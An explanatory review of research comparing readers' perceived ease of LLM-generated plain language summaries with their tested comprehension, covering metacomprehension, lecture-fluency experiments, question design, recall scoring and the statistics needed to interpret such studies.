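# Perceived Ease and Tested Understanding of AI-Generated Text

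## What it means for a text to seem clear and to be understood

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting the next piece of it. People often use them to rewrite technical text so that readers without training in the subject can follow it. To check whether this has worked, researchers can ask readers to rate the text, for instance for simplicity, or test what they understood from it. The ratings and test results do not always agree.

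One study examined whether the breast milk of mothers infected with Zika contains infectious virus. Suppose that one group of people reads a summary by the study's authors and another group reads an LLM's summary. Both groups give their summary an average of 4 out of 5 for simplicity. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the first group gets 75% of them right while the second gets 60%. Someone who collected only the ratings would conclude that the summaries were equally good. These scores are hypothetical, but *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern with summaries of 50 biomedical papers.

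### Ease, confidence, understanding and truth

Researchers measure a reader's impression of how easy a text is with a rating scale, on which the reader picks one of a fixed set of answers, usually numbered from 1 to 5. Leroy, Kauchak and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, call this impression perceived difficulty. Their readers chose from four answers, from "very difficult to understand" to "very easy to understand", and the highest number meant the easiest text. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, used a five-point scale on which the highest number meant the hardest text, so averages should be compared only after checking which way each scale runs.

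Psychologists call readers' judgement of their own understanding metacomprehension. A reader can find a text easy to read and still suspect that they have missed the point. Questionnaires often combine the two judgements, how easy the text is and how well the reader understood it. To measure simplicity, Guo and colleagues asked how easy the summary was to understand, which a reader can hardly answer without first deciding whether they understood it. *Plain language summaries* (Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 90 publications, grouped both kinds of question under "Understanding". One of its examples asks readers how far they agree that "I understand this research more after reading this abstract". The two judgements are also psychologically related, because people judge their own understanding partly by processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to take information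 in.

Measuring what readers understood, rather than how clear a text seemed to them, takes a task with right and wrong answers. Tested comprehension is the share of questions about the text's content that a reader answers correctly. Stoll and colleagues' review puts these tests under the heading "Knowledge". The questions vary widely in depth. One of the review's examples asks whether the research was about HIV, the related cat virus FIV or influenza, which a reader could answer after a glance at the title. Another asks how the reader would explain external cephalic version (turning a baby in the womb by pressing on the mother's abdomen) to a friend, which requires understanding what the procedure is.

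In free recall, the researcher takes the text away and asks people to write down everything they remember, without prompts. This gives readers less help than a multiple-choice question, which shows them the correct answer among the options, where they may recognise it. Researchers can score free recall in several ways, which do not always agree. In the Zika case, a good comprehension question would ask what the RNA in the milk shows. A reader who answers that the baby will catch the virus has missed the main point, even if the summary seemed simple.

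Finally, a text that readers understand correctly may still be untrue. If the LLM's summary had stated flatly that mothers pass Zika to their babies through breast milk, readers would find that sentence easy, feel sure they had understood it, and be right about what it meant. They would also get full marks on a test written from the summary. But the claim goes beyond the study's evidence, and readers would have to compare the summary with the source to find the problem. Researchers call agreement between a summary and its source "faithfulness".

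*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, a trial protocol by Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025), separates understanding, trust and accuracy unusually well. The trial compares AI-assisted and human summaries of systematic reviews of medical evidence published by the organisation Cochrane. Readers answer ten multiple-choice questions on each summary and rate their agreement with five statements about trust, one of which is that they are confident in the summary's accuracy. Two experts check that accuracy by comparing every statement in the summary with the full review, which the readers have not looked at.

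A middle course is to have lay readers compare the summary with its source. Guo and colleagues showed readers the summary and the scientific abstract side by side and asked them to rate how accurately the summary matched the abstract. These ratings measure perceived faithfulness and are weaker evidence than an expert check, because people who need a plain summary often struggle to tell where it departs from the technical original.

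### Why plain language summaries became the main test case

A plain language summary is a short account of a research finding for people without specialist training. It usually appears alongside the ordinary abstract, which is written for researchers. Stoll and colleagues found length limits ranging from 50 words at one journal to 750 in one guideline. Cochrane's *Standards for Plain Language Summaries* (2013) required every review to include a summary that the general public could understand, ideally 400 words long and at most 700. A more recent study, *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, lists patients, caregivers and policymakers among the intended readers and gives a sixth-grade reading level, that of a child of about 11 or 12, as the upper limit.

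This purpose makes the summaries convenient for an experiment, because a plain language summary has failed if lay readers do not understand it. According to Stoll and colleagues, people have to understand the evidence before they can gain knowledge from it, and they need that knowledge to make informed decisions, such as whether to have a treatment.

There is also the practical reason that thousands of human-written versions already exist. In *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) collected 62,886 scientific abstracts from 12 biomedical journals, each with a lay summary by the paper's authors or another expert. An experimenter can ask an LLM for a plain summary of an abstract and compare it with the human-written one. The later study of 50 papers drew its material from this collection.

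The Zika paper is also in the collection, and its human summary adds background as well as replacing hard words with easy ones. It starts with the outbreak in Brazil and explains that finding a virus's RNA does not mean that intact virus is present. Such additions are common. When two annotators checked 250 pairs of passages chosen to capture background explanation, they found information from outside the abstract in 62.8% of them. An LLM given only the abstract has to supply this background from its training or leave it out.

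Human summaries are still not a gold standard. Stoll and colleagues found no empirical support for most of the criteria in the guidelines that human writers follow, so a generated summary that equals a human one may have equalled a text that nobody ever tested on readers. Results also depend heavily on the comparator, the text that researchers compare the generated one with. Improving on a technical abstract should be easier than improving on a competent writer's plain summary, so a study that shows a generated text is better than the abstract has not shown that it is better than the summary. The material is also narrow, since most of these texts are short and medical.

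### The statistics needed to read the experiments

The simplest result is the difference between two groups' average scores. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, people who read texts from the *British Medical Journal* rated their difficulty at 2.59 on average on a five-point scale, while lay summaries from the same publisher got 1.76, so the summaries seemed easier by 0.83 points. But readers answered 72% of the questions about the lay summaries correctly and 76% of those about the journal texts. This doesn't show that the lay summaries were harder to understand, because each text had its own questions and those on the journal texts may have been easier. A fair comparison of two versions of a text requires asking the same questions about both.

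A correlation describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one falls in perfect step as the other rises, to 1, where they rise in perfect step, and a value near 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Ahmed and colleagues correlated readers' responses with the SMOG index, a formula that estimates a text's difficulty from its long words. The index modestly predicted how difficult a text seemed (a correlation of 0.33) but not the share of questions answered correctly (0.01). Readers also tended to remember less of texts with a higher index, with a correlation of −0.34 for free recall. One test of the reader can therefore pick up an effect that another misses.

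Two groups can have the same average rating but different average scores, even if ratings and scores are positively correlated within each group. In the two groups who read about Zika, for example, the people who found their summary simpler may also have scored higher than others in their group. The average rating could still be 4 in both groups while the average score was 75% in one and 60% in the other. Ratings would then help identify which readers had understood their summary, but not which summary was better.

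Every such figure comes from a sample of people, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval is a range around the measured result that allows for this variation. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, which means that the data are compatible with no difference. People tend to forget that the data are also compatible with every other value in the interval.

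Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) published the results of the Cochrane trial under the same main title as the protocol. Readers gave the AI-assisted summaries a mean trust score of 3.98 out of 5 and the human ones 3.91. The interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.18, which includes zero, so the difference was not significant. This was a non-inferiority trial, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-assisted summaries as no worse if trust in them was at most half a point lower. The whole interval lay well above that limit, which is positive evidence that any loss of trust was small.

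The same trial used a readability formula to estimate the summaries' school grade levels. The AI-assisted texts were slightly easier on average, at 8.20 versus 8.38 for the human ones, but again the difference was not significant. This time, though, the interval included the possibility that the AI-assisted texts were up to 1.72 grades harder, so the trial could not rule out a difference beyond its margin of one grade. It had only three summaries of each kind, which is very few for estimating a grade level.

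A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two things are the same. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the usual test assumes there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would then be, so it can count against that assumption but never confirm it. To argue that two things are alike, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data exclude one of that size. Many researchers do not do this. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles treated it as a sign of no effect. Their standard was strict, since they counted even mild phrases such as "the groups were similar".

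A claim that ratings and understanding diverge is usually based on finding that comprehension scores differ significantly between two versions of a text while ratings do not. The methods article *Interaction effect* explains that a significant result in one comparison and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the second effect is absent. Readers may have slightly preferred the version they understood better, in a study too small to detect the preference. Ratings would then have favored the same version as the scores, but too weakly to be useful.

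Even with these cautions, the published results on generated text conflict. Guo and colleagues found that readers understood human-written summaries better than unedited ones from OpenAI's GPT-4. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports that text simplified by Google's Gemini model helped readers, and the Cochrane trial found that comprehension of AI-assisted summaries was no worse than that of human ones, within the trial's margin. The studies did not all test the same kind of text, because in the Cochrane trial people checked the AI's drafts and corrected numerical errors before any reader saw them.

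## How readers judge their own understanding

People often believe they have understood a text until they try to explain it to someone else and find they have little to say. *Self-regulated learning* (Hoffmann, 2021), an interview with the education researcher Anja Prinz, describes this as a familiar experience. It can happen because readers cannot observe their own understanding directly. They estimate it from cues, such as how smoothly the reading went, how familiar the subject was and how much it interested them.

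### From cues to a judgement

*The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, 2019) describes how people take in a text at several levels. They remember some of the exact words and what individual statements meant. They also build a mental model of what the text describes, which psychologists call the situation model, by connecting its statements with each other and with what they already knew. In the Zika case, readers can repeat from memory that the milk contained viral RNA, but they need a good situation model to see what that does and doesn't prove.

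When a researcher asks readers to rate how well they understood a text, they base the rating on whatever cues come to mind. Some cues are available before they start reading, including their interest in the topic, its familiarity, the length of the text and their opinion of their own ability. Someone who considers themselves an expert on viruses could give a high rating after seeing only the title. Other cues come from the reading itself, but they reflect different levels of understanding. Being able to repeat a phrase is evidence that a reader remembers the words, but it takes a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes, to explain why one finding follows from another.

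Readers' judgements of their own understanding are accurate only to the extent that the cues they rely on predict their test performance. For example, noticing that they can recall many details gives readers a good basis for predicting their score on questions about details, but it may be nearly useless for predicting whether they can apply the text to a new case.

### Relative accuracy and bias

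In a typical experiment, people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one and then take a test on each. Suppose that a reader predicts how many of five questions they will answer correctly on each of four texts, with these invented results:

| Text | Predicted correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 5 | 3 |
| Antibiotics | 4 | 4 |
| Ice ages | 3 | 1 |
| Monetary policy | 2 | 2 |

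Bias is the average prediction minus the average score. Here it is 3.5 − 2.5, so the reader was overconfident by one question per text.

Relative accuracy is how well the reader's judgements separate the texts they understood better from those they understood worse. Researchers often measure it with a gamma correlation, which compares the texts in pairs. Four texts make six pairs. In four of them, the text with the higher prediction also got the higher score. The reader had the order wrong for volcanoes and antibiotics, and for ice ages and monetary policy. Gamma is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total of the two:

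gamma = (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33

A reader who guessed would get about 0 on average. Pairs with a tie in either column drop out of the calculation.

The two measures are independent. If this reader had lowered every prediction by one, the bias would have disappeared and gamma would still be 0.33.

Gamma also doesn't account for how large the differences are. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the same four texts is 0.60, because the reader's two mistakes involved texts that were close together in both predictions and scores. Griffin and colleagues preferred the Pearson correlation for this reason, though they found the same pattern with gamma.

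They also warn that bias depends on how much a text teaches as well as on how well readers judge their own understanding. If someone rewrote the four texts more clearly and the reader's average score rose to 3.5, the overconfidence would disappear without any improvement in the reader's judgement. Conversely, a text that teaches less will make its readers look more overconfident, even if they feel as confident as the readers of a better text.

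Readers are usually poor at telling which texts they understood better (relative accuracy). Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.26. If this correlation were a gamma, readers would rank the better-understood text higher in 62% of untied pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The average varied with factors including the readers' level of education, the format of the test questions and when readers made their predictions.

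Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring* that readers judge their own understanding even less accurately when the texts resemble each other. This may matter for plain language summaries, since a reader asked to compare two versions of the same paper has to distinguish between texts that overlap almost completely.

The tests probably explain part of the weak correlation between how well readers think they understand a text and how well they score. Most studies ask only five or six questions per text, which measures understanding imprecisely and lowers the correlation even for people who judge themselves well.

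### Why readers fall back on memory

Griffin and colleagues suspected that readers judge their understanding mainly by how much they can remember. They gave 120 undergraduates six difficult texts on subjects such as volcanoes and evolution, and two tests on each text. The memory test covered details stated in a single sentence, such as how many of the world's volcanoes lie around the Pacific. The inference test covered things readers had to work out, such as where a volcano is least likely to occur. The text said that most volcanoes occur at the edges of continents, along island chains or under the sea, so the answer was the middle of a continent.

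When students knew only that a test was coming, their judgements predicted their memory scores better than their inference scores. The difference was 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average). A later experiment found a difference about as large, but it was not statistically significant with only 24 students in that group.

The researchers reversed the pattern by telling students that the test would require them to connect different parts of the text and giving them example questions. The students' judgements then predicted their inference scores better than their memory scores, by 0.69 standard deviations. The description alone was enough, but example questions alone were not, perhaps because students took them for hard memory questions. The instruction still helped when students received it after reading, too late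 to change how they read the texts, so at least part of its effect was on how they judged their understanding.

When researchers word a rating scale as "How easy was this to understand?", readers have to decide for themselves what "understand" means, and many seem to take it as "remember".

Readers can also judge their understanding more accurately if they first have to use what they understood. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) collects several such results. When adults listed keywords for each text some time after reading it, the gamma correlation between their judgements and scores rose from 0.27 to about 0.70. When college students wrote delayed summaries, it rose from 0.28 to 0.60 in one study and from 0.21 to 0.64 in another.

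The usual explanation is that memory for exact words fades faster than the situation model. Someone who summarises a text straight after reading can rely on its wording. Later, they have to rebuild the content from what they understood, and how hard they find this helps them judge their understanding.

In *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that first-year university students in China, tested on texts in Chinese and English, judged their own understanding more accurately without a retrieval interval than with one, so waiting does not by itself improve accuracy.

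The gains from keywords and summaries are also less dependable than the best results suggest. Across 28 comparisons, techniques meant to direct readers to their situation model improved relative accuracy by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, a medium effect. Engelen and colleagues found no benefit among 255 Dutch sixth-graders, whose overall gamma was 0.10 whether or not they wrote anything. Having access to the keywords and summaries didn't help their teachers tell which texts a child had understood, either. The study's tests were not very internally consistent, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

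### Lectures that differ only in delivery

Texts that are easy to read usually differ from hard ones in content as well as wording, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of ease. Psychologists have therefore tried to change how easy something feels while keeping the information the same. Many of these experiments used recorded lectures.

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and other psychologists showed students one of two videos, about a minute long, in which the same instructor delivered the same script. In one she faced the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from her notes and stumbled over words. Students rated the instructor 4.2 out of 5 on average in the fluent video and 1.5 in the halting one. Those who saw the fluent video predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did, while the other group's predictions were close to their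 results. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered.

A one-minute video with ten simple ideas is not much like a lecture. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty. Students saw the same slides and animations in both versions and heard the instructor without seeing her. They then predicted their score on a 20-question multiple-choice test. The three experiments differed mainly in when students took it:

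| Time of test | Predicted, fluent | Predicted, halting | Scored, fluent | Scored, halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a minute later | 62% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| After 10 minutes | 44% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
| After a day | 63% | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Students again thought much better of the fluent instructor, rating them more organised, knowledgeable and effective, but the test scores they predicted for themselves did not differ significantly between the lectures in any of the experiments. Actual scores differed significantly only when students were tested after a day, and they were higher for the fluent lecture.

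In the third experiment, the researchers asked students what they had based their predictions on. Most cited the difficulty of the material or their own ability to learn. Among the 33 who said they had relied heavily on the instructor, only those who heard the fluent version of the lecture, rather than the halting one, were overconfident. Just 12 of the 33 had heard the fluent version, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. However, among all the students who heard the fluent version, those who relied more on the instructor tended to be more overconfident.

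The wording of the question also mattered. When students in the same experiment rated how much they felt they had learned on a five-point scale, the fluent group's ratings were significantly higher (3.32 against 2.77). The speaker's manner may affect a general rating like this more than a predicted test score, because predicting a score may prompt people to think about the material and the test. Researchers studying generated text usually ask for something closer to the general rating.

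Later experiments have mostly found that fluent delivery raises perceived learning without raising scores. In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, Witherby and Carpenter had students watch a 22-minute lecture at home, where a halting speaker might more easily lose their attention. Students who watched a fluent speaker thought they had learned more than those who watched a halting one, but they scored no better. Poor picture quality affected neither perceived learning nor scores.

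*Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) is the main exception. In its three experiments, which used free-recall tests, students generally predicted they would remember more from the fluent lecturer, and they did remember more.

Good delivery may also help in ways that a single test does not measure. In *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), fluency again raised students' judgements of how much they had learned but not their test scores. However, students who saw the fluent lecture were more interested in the material and more willing to attend the class. None of these lecture experiments found that fluent delivery significantly reduced learning.

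### Type size and legibility

Experiments with type change even less, since the words stay the same. Ball et al. (2014) had people study terms and their definitions. Bold type and type size each affected how well people thought they had learned the definitions, but neither affected what they remembered. A border around the text did not affect their judgements.

Making type harder to read has similar results. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* summarises research in which people judged information in unclear print or awkward fonts harder to learn but usually performed no worse. A 2018 meta-analysis of experiments on educational texts found that hard-to-read type lowered people's judgements of their learning but had no reliable effect on recall.

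Pooled results give little reason to expect that hard-to-read type improves learning in general. Some psychologists had hoped it would, by making people read more carefully. A few studies found better performance, mostly on reasoning tasks where people tend to give the first answer that comes to mind.

These experiments show that ease can change a judgement even when it doesn't affect the result. But font is a minor feature of a text, and readers of two summaries in the same font can use more informative differences to judge them.

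### When more effort means more learning

A cue can also mislead people. In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) studied situations in which people are less likely to recall something later if it comes to mind easily now. In three experiments, people predicted that they would be more likely to recall what they had first retrieved easily, so their predictions did not match what they later recalled.

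Deslauriers et al. (2019) found a similar reversal in university teaching. They randomly assigned students to a conventional lecture or to active learning, in which students work on the material in class, with identical course materials. The active group learned more but felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers et al. attribute this partly to the extra mental effort of active learning, which students apparently took as a sign that they were learning badly. They also describe a successful attempt to correct the misperception.

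Of these experiments, this one shows most clearly that asking people how much they learned can make the worse option look better. However, it changed much more than ease, because active learning gives students different things to do. Those activities presumably produced both the learning and the effort, so the result does not imply that making a text more tiring to read would help anyone understand it.

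### Why ease is often a good guide

People probably rely on ease because it is often a good guide to how well they understand a text. Texts often feel hard because they are badly organised, assume knowledge the reader lacks or leave out steps in an argument, and these problems also make them harder to understand. Carpenter and colleagues cite an experiment in which making a passage less coherent reduced both people's confidence that they would remember it and how much they did remember. Ahmed and colleagues' readers also tended to recall less of the texts that a readability formula scored as harder.

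The students in the 22-minute lecture experiments also had some ability to predict their scores. Within each group, those who predicted higher scores tended to get them, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.44. These correlations compare students with each other, so they partly reflect students' knowledge of their own general ability. They do not measure relative accuracy, which compares the same person's judgements of different texts.

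Experiments that change only delivery or typography show that ease can mislead people. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary reading, because they deliberately remove the normal connection between ease and content.

### What would make the cue fail for generated text

None of these experiments used text written by an LLM. They suggest a hypothesis about why readers might misjudge how well they understand such text, but it needs to be tested directly.

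The ease of reading generated text would mislead readers about their understanding only if it came from something that does not help them answer questions about the content. An LLM might write smooth sentences in familiar words even when it has left out the background and connections that readers need for a situation model. People who are careful with the sentences of a summary may also be careful with the explanation, which would make easy human writing more likely to explain its subject well. If this link is weaker in generated text, readers who learned from human writing to trust ease would trust it too much.

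*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) raises a concern about introductory texts in general. A simplistic overview that makes a complex topic seem easy could weaken the match between readers' confidence and their knowledge, while a text that shows the topic's complexity could remind them that they are novices.

Readers would also have to judge their understanding more by the ease of the prose than by the difficulty of the subject. Most students who heard the 22-minute lecture didn't judge mainly by the instructor, and on average her delivery barely affected their predictions. People reading a summary about viral RNA may similarly notice that the subject is hard, even if the sentences are smooth.

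Finally, for a group's average rating to mislead, many readers would have to make the same mistake. The average can still have some value when average relative accuracy is 0.24, because individual errors partly cancel out over many readers. One person may overrate a summary because the topic interests them, while another underrates it because they are tired. But if a polished style makes every generated summary feel half a point easier to everyone, asking more readers won't remove that error.

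Even then, ease alone would not explain what Guo and colleagues found. In the lecture experiments, participants mostly came away with better impressions but learned the same amount. Readers in Guo and colleagues' study rated the two kinds of summary similarly but understood the generated ones less well. Something about the generated summaries must have made them harder to learn from, or at least made the questions harder to answer, and the summaries' ease could then have kept readers from noticing.

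An experiment could test this explanation. If smooth prose hides missing connections, the gap between readers' ratings and their test scores should be larger on inference questions than on questions about details. The gap should also shrink when readers summarise the text from memory, some time after reading it, before giving their ratings. But if generated text feels easy because it explains the subject well, ratings and scores should rise together.

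## How comprehension and recall are measured and compared

The way researchers test readers affects whether an experiment finds a gap between ease ratings and understanding. Most studies of generated text use multiple-choice questions, and some also use free recall. Either test can miss a real difference between two texts or produce a difference that has little to do with understanding.

### Guessing and ceiling effects

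People can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question without understanding the text. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five options and 50% of the time with two. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read summaries of court decisions answered one question of each kind about every case, so guessing on both would give an average score of 35%.

Guessing also makes differences look smaller. If readers know the answers to 30% of five-option questions about one text and 50% about another, and guess the rest, they will score 44% and 60%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 16-point difference in scores. A formula can correct for this, but it assumes that readers who don't know an answer choose at random from all the options, when most can rule out one or two.

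An "I don't know" option helps only if it scores higher than a wrong answer. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had people judge eight statements as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A person who knew nothing would average 50% by guessing but get zero by choosing "I don't know". This could distort comparisons between a smooth text and a rough one, because readers who feel more confident may guess more often and score higher for that reason alone.

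Guessing is harder when readers have to select every correct option, as in *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised health summaries. With five options, there are 31 ways to tick at least one, so a random answer is completely correct about 3% of the time. Researchers then have to decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer.

Questions can also be too easy. If readers of both texts get about 95% right, the scores leave no room for the better text's advantage to appear, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Very hard questions also hide differences, because everyone scores near chance. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Google's study of its Gemini model, found that simplifying a text tended to help most on the questions that readers of the original most often got wrong. Some of that pattern would appear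 even if simplification helped equally on every question, because a question with a score that is low partly by chance in one group will usually have a higher score in the other.

### Remembering the words and understanding the situation

Most of the terms for describing what a question tests come from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish the reader's situation model from the textbase, which is only the meaning the text itself expresses.

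Their example is a passage explaining that blood flows from the heart's upper chambers (atria) down into the lower ones (ventricles) through openings called valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase could repeat this, say that the passage was about valves, and answer a factual question such as "What are the openings called?" To answer an inference question such as "What happens if a valve doesn't shut?", the reader has to picture the chambers and see that blood would leak back up.

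Factual questions are easier to write and mark, but a reader may be able to answer them by recognising a phrase. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) analysed an experiment that separated memory for phrases from memory for meaning. People read short stories about familiar events, such as going to the cinema, and then said whether they had seen each test sentence before. Some sentences came straight from the story, while others were paraphrases, inferences a reader would naturally draw, or new sentences that fit the topic.

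The differences between people's responses to these sentences measured each kind of memory. If people recognised the original sentences better than the paraphrases, they remembered the wording. If they accepted paraphrases more than inferences, they remembered what the story had stated. If they accepted inferences more than new sentences that suited the topic, they remembered the situation.

Separate groups took the test immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days and after four days. Only the immediate group showed any memory for wording. Memory for what the story had stated weakened over the four days but did not disappear, and memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warned that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task, and the stories they used were predictable ones about everyday life. A summary of a virology paper gives lay readers much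 less to build a situation model from.

Most studies of generated text test people straight after reading, while they can still remember the wording. A question that repeats a phrase from the text may then measure little besides memory of the wording. Researchers can avoid this by wording questions differently from every version of the text, or by testing people later.

### Answering with or without the text

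Readers can see the text while answering an open-book test but not a closed-book test, so the closed-book test measures recall as well as comprehension. Accuracy in the Gemini study was up to about nine percentage points lower without the text.

Open-book questions have a different weakness, which is that people can answer them by searching the text without understanding it. For example, a person can find the sentence that contains "valves" without knowing what a valve does. In a pilot study, the same researchers noticed that people given long texts seemed to be searching for the answer rather than trying to understand what they read, so the main experiment used shorter texts. Inference questions are harder to answer by searching, because no single sentence contains the answer.

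The more appropriate test depends on how people will use the text. Someone reading a leaflet at home can look back at it, but someone discussing it with a doctor a week later has to rely on memory.

### Which text the questions come from

Even when readers of both versions answer the same questions, those questions can favour one version. Consider two invented summaries of the Zika study:

- Summary A covers the outbreak in Brazil, the RNA in the milk, and why RNA doesn't prove that intact virus is present.
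- Summary B covers the RNA in the milk, how many mothers took part, and when the researchers collected the samples.

Suppose that the summaries are equally clear. Readers get 90% of questions right when their summary covers the point and 25% when it doesn't, because they have to guess among four options. With one question on each point, the average scores are:

| Source of the questions | Readers of A | Readers of B |
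|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 90% | 47% |
| Summary B | 47% | 90% |
| All five points | 64% | 64% |
| Only the point in both | 90% | 90% |

Summary A would beat summary B by 43 points if the experimenter wrote the questions from A, and the result would be reversed if the questions were written from B. Neither result shows that one summary explains things better.

The missing content may still matter. A reader who never learns that RNA is different from intact virus could draw the wrong conclusion about breastfeeding, so it is reasonable to count this omission against summary B. Not knowing how many mothers took part is much less serious. Researchers therefore need to decide, before seeing the summaries, what readers should learn. Reporting separate scores for the questions readers can answer from either version also helps. A difference on those questions suggests that one version is clearer,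 while a difference on the others may only show that one version left something out.

For the Gemini study, researchers wrote the questions from the original texts without seeing the simplified ones, so they could not choose questions that suited the model's output. If this method favoured either version, it favoured the original, because readers of a simplified text could lose marks for anything it left out but got no credit for learning from explanations the model had added.

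According to the Cochrane trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), the ten questions on each summary follow Cochrane's own template. Three of them cover the main results, two cover the limits and certainty of the evidence, and one covers how current the evidence is. The summaries in both groups were meant to include this information, so it is fair for a summary to score lower if it leaves any of it out.

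Even experts disagree about which questions are worth asking. Chan and colleagues had three medical annotators choose four questions from ten candidates for each research abstract. On the ten abstracts all three annotated, the questions that annotators agreed on made up 41% of all the questions they chose. Two people choosing at random would have averaged about 27%. The annotators settled their differences by discussion, but another panel might well have produced a noticeably different test.

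Researchers increasingly use LLMs to draft the questions, which could favour text written by the same model. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the summaries and Meta's Llama 3 to write the questions, which people then reviewed.

### Three ways to score free recall

Free recall prevents guessing among options, and researchers don't have to choose in advance which three or four facts to ask about. But they need to decide how to score what people write.

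The most thorough method is to count the idea units, or propositions, in a reader's answer. In 1978 Kintsch and van Dijk split the opening paragraph of a research report into 46 propositions, each consisting of a relation and the things it connects. "The police harassed the students" is one proposition, and that the harassment was continuous is another. A scorer gives full credit for a proposition even if the reader paraphrases it.

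Scoring written recall takes a lot of work, partly because people write more than they remember. Kintsch and van Dijk had students recall a report immediately, after one month or after three months. The students who waited wrote only about a quarter to a third less than those who didn't, but the share of statements that matched the text fell from 72% immediately to 48% after three months. Much of the rest was detail they had reconstructed, mostly correctly, from general knowledge. Length is therefore a poor measure of how much someone remembers. Even a statement that matches the text may be a correct guess, so the researchers treated their counts of remembered propositions as upper limits.

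A quicker method is to judge whether the answer contains the main idea. Zhi and colleagues gave each reader one point for correctly summarising a document's main idea, half a point for a partly correct summary and nothing otherwise. This method also allows paraphrases, but it ignores most of the detail, and scorers may disagree about what deserves half a point.

The cheapest method is for a program to count the words that the answer shares with the text. Guo and colleagues scored recall in this way. To see how it can go wrong, take this two-sentence text: "The milk contained RNA from the Zika virus. This does not prove that the milk can infect babies." It has 15 different words and, on a simple count, three idea units: the milk contained RNA, the RNA came from Zika, and this doesn't prove that the milk can infect babies. Here are three invented answers, with word overlap calculated as the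 share of the text's 15 words that each one contains:

| Recall answer | Idea units | Main idea | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mothers had Zika genetic material in their milk, but that alone is no evidence of newborns catching it." | 3 of 3 | 1 | 20% |
| "There was Zika RNA in the milk." | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 27% |
| "The milk contained the Zika virus. This proves that the milk can infect babies." | 0 of 3 | 0 | 67% |

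Counting the words each answer shares with the text ranks the two readers in the wrong order. The reader who understood everything shares only "Zika", "milk" and "that" with the text, while the reader who got the message backwards repeats ten of its words. Real answers will seldom be this extreme, and over many readers, those who remember more probably repeat more of the text's words. But the method will miss a difference in understanding if readers of the better text are more likely to put it in their own words.

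Scoring recall by having a program count the words an answer shares with the text can favour one version of a text for reasons unrelated to memory. People tend to write "babies" whether they read "babies" or "neonates", so readers of the plainer text will match more of its words even if both groups remember equally well. If the program divides the number of shared words by the number in the text, readers of a longer text also have to write a longer answer to get the same score.

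All three methods depend on people making an effort. In pilots for the Gemini study, many free-text answers were too short to be useful. The researchers suspected that people on a paid survey platform had a reason to finish quickly, and used multiple-choice questions instead.

### How many readers a comparison needs

A good test can still miss a difference if too few people take it. Researchers commonly plan for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of readers they then need in each group is

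n = 15.7 × (SD / difference)²

where SD is the standard deviation of readers' scores. The 15.7 comes from how much the difference between two group averages varies from one sample to another. Its standard error, which measures this variation, is SD × √(2/n). A difference is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 × SD × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, as the multiplier.

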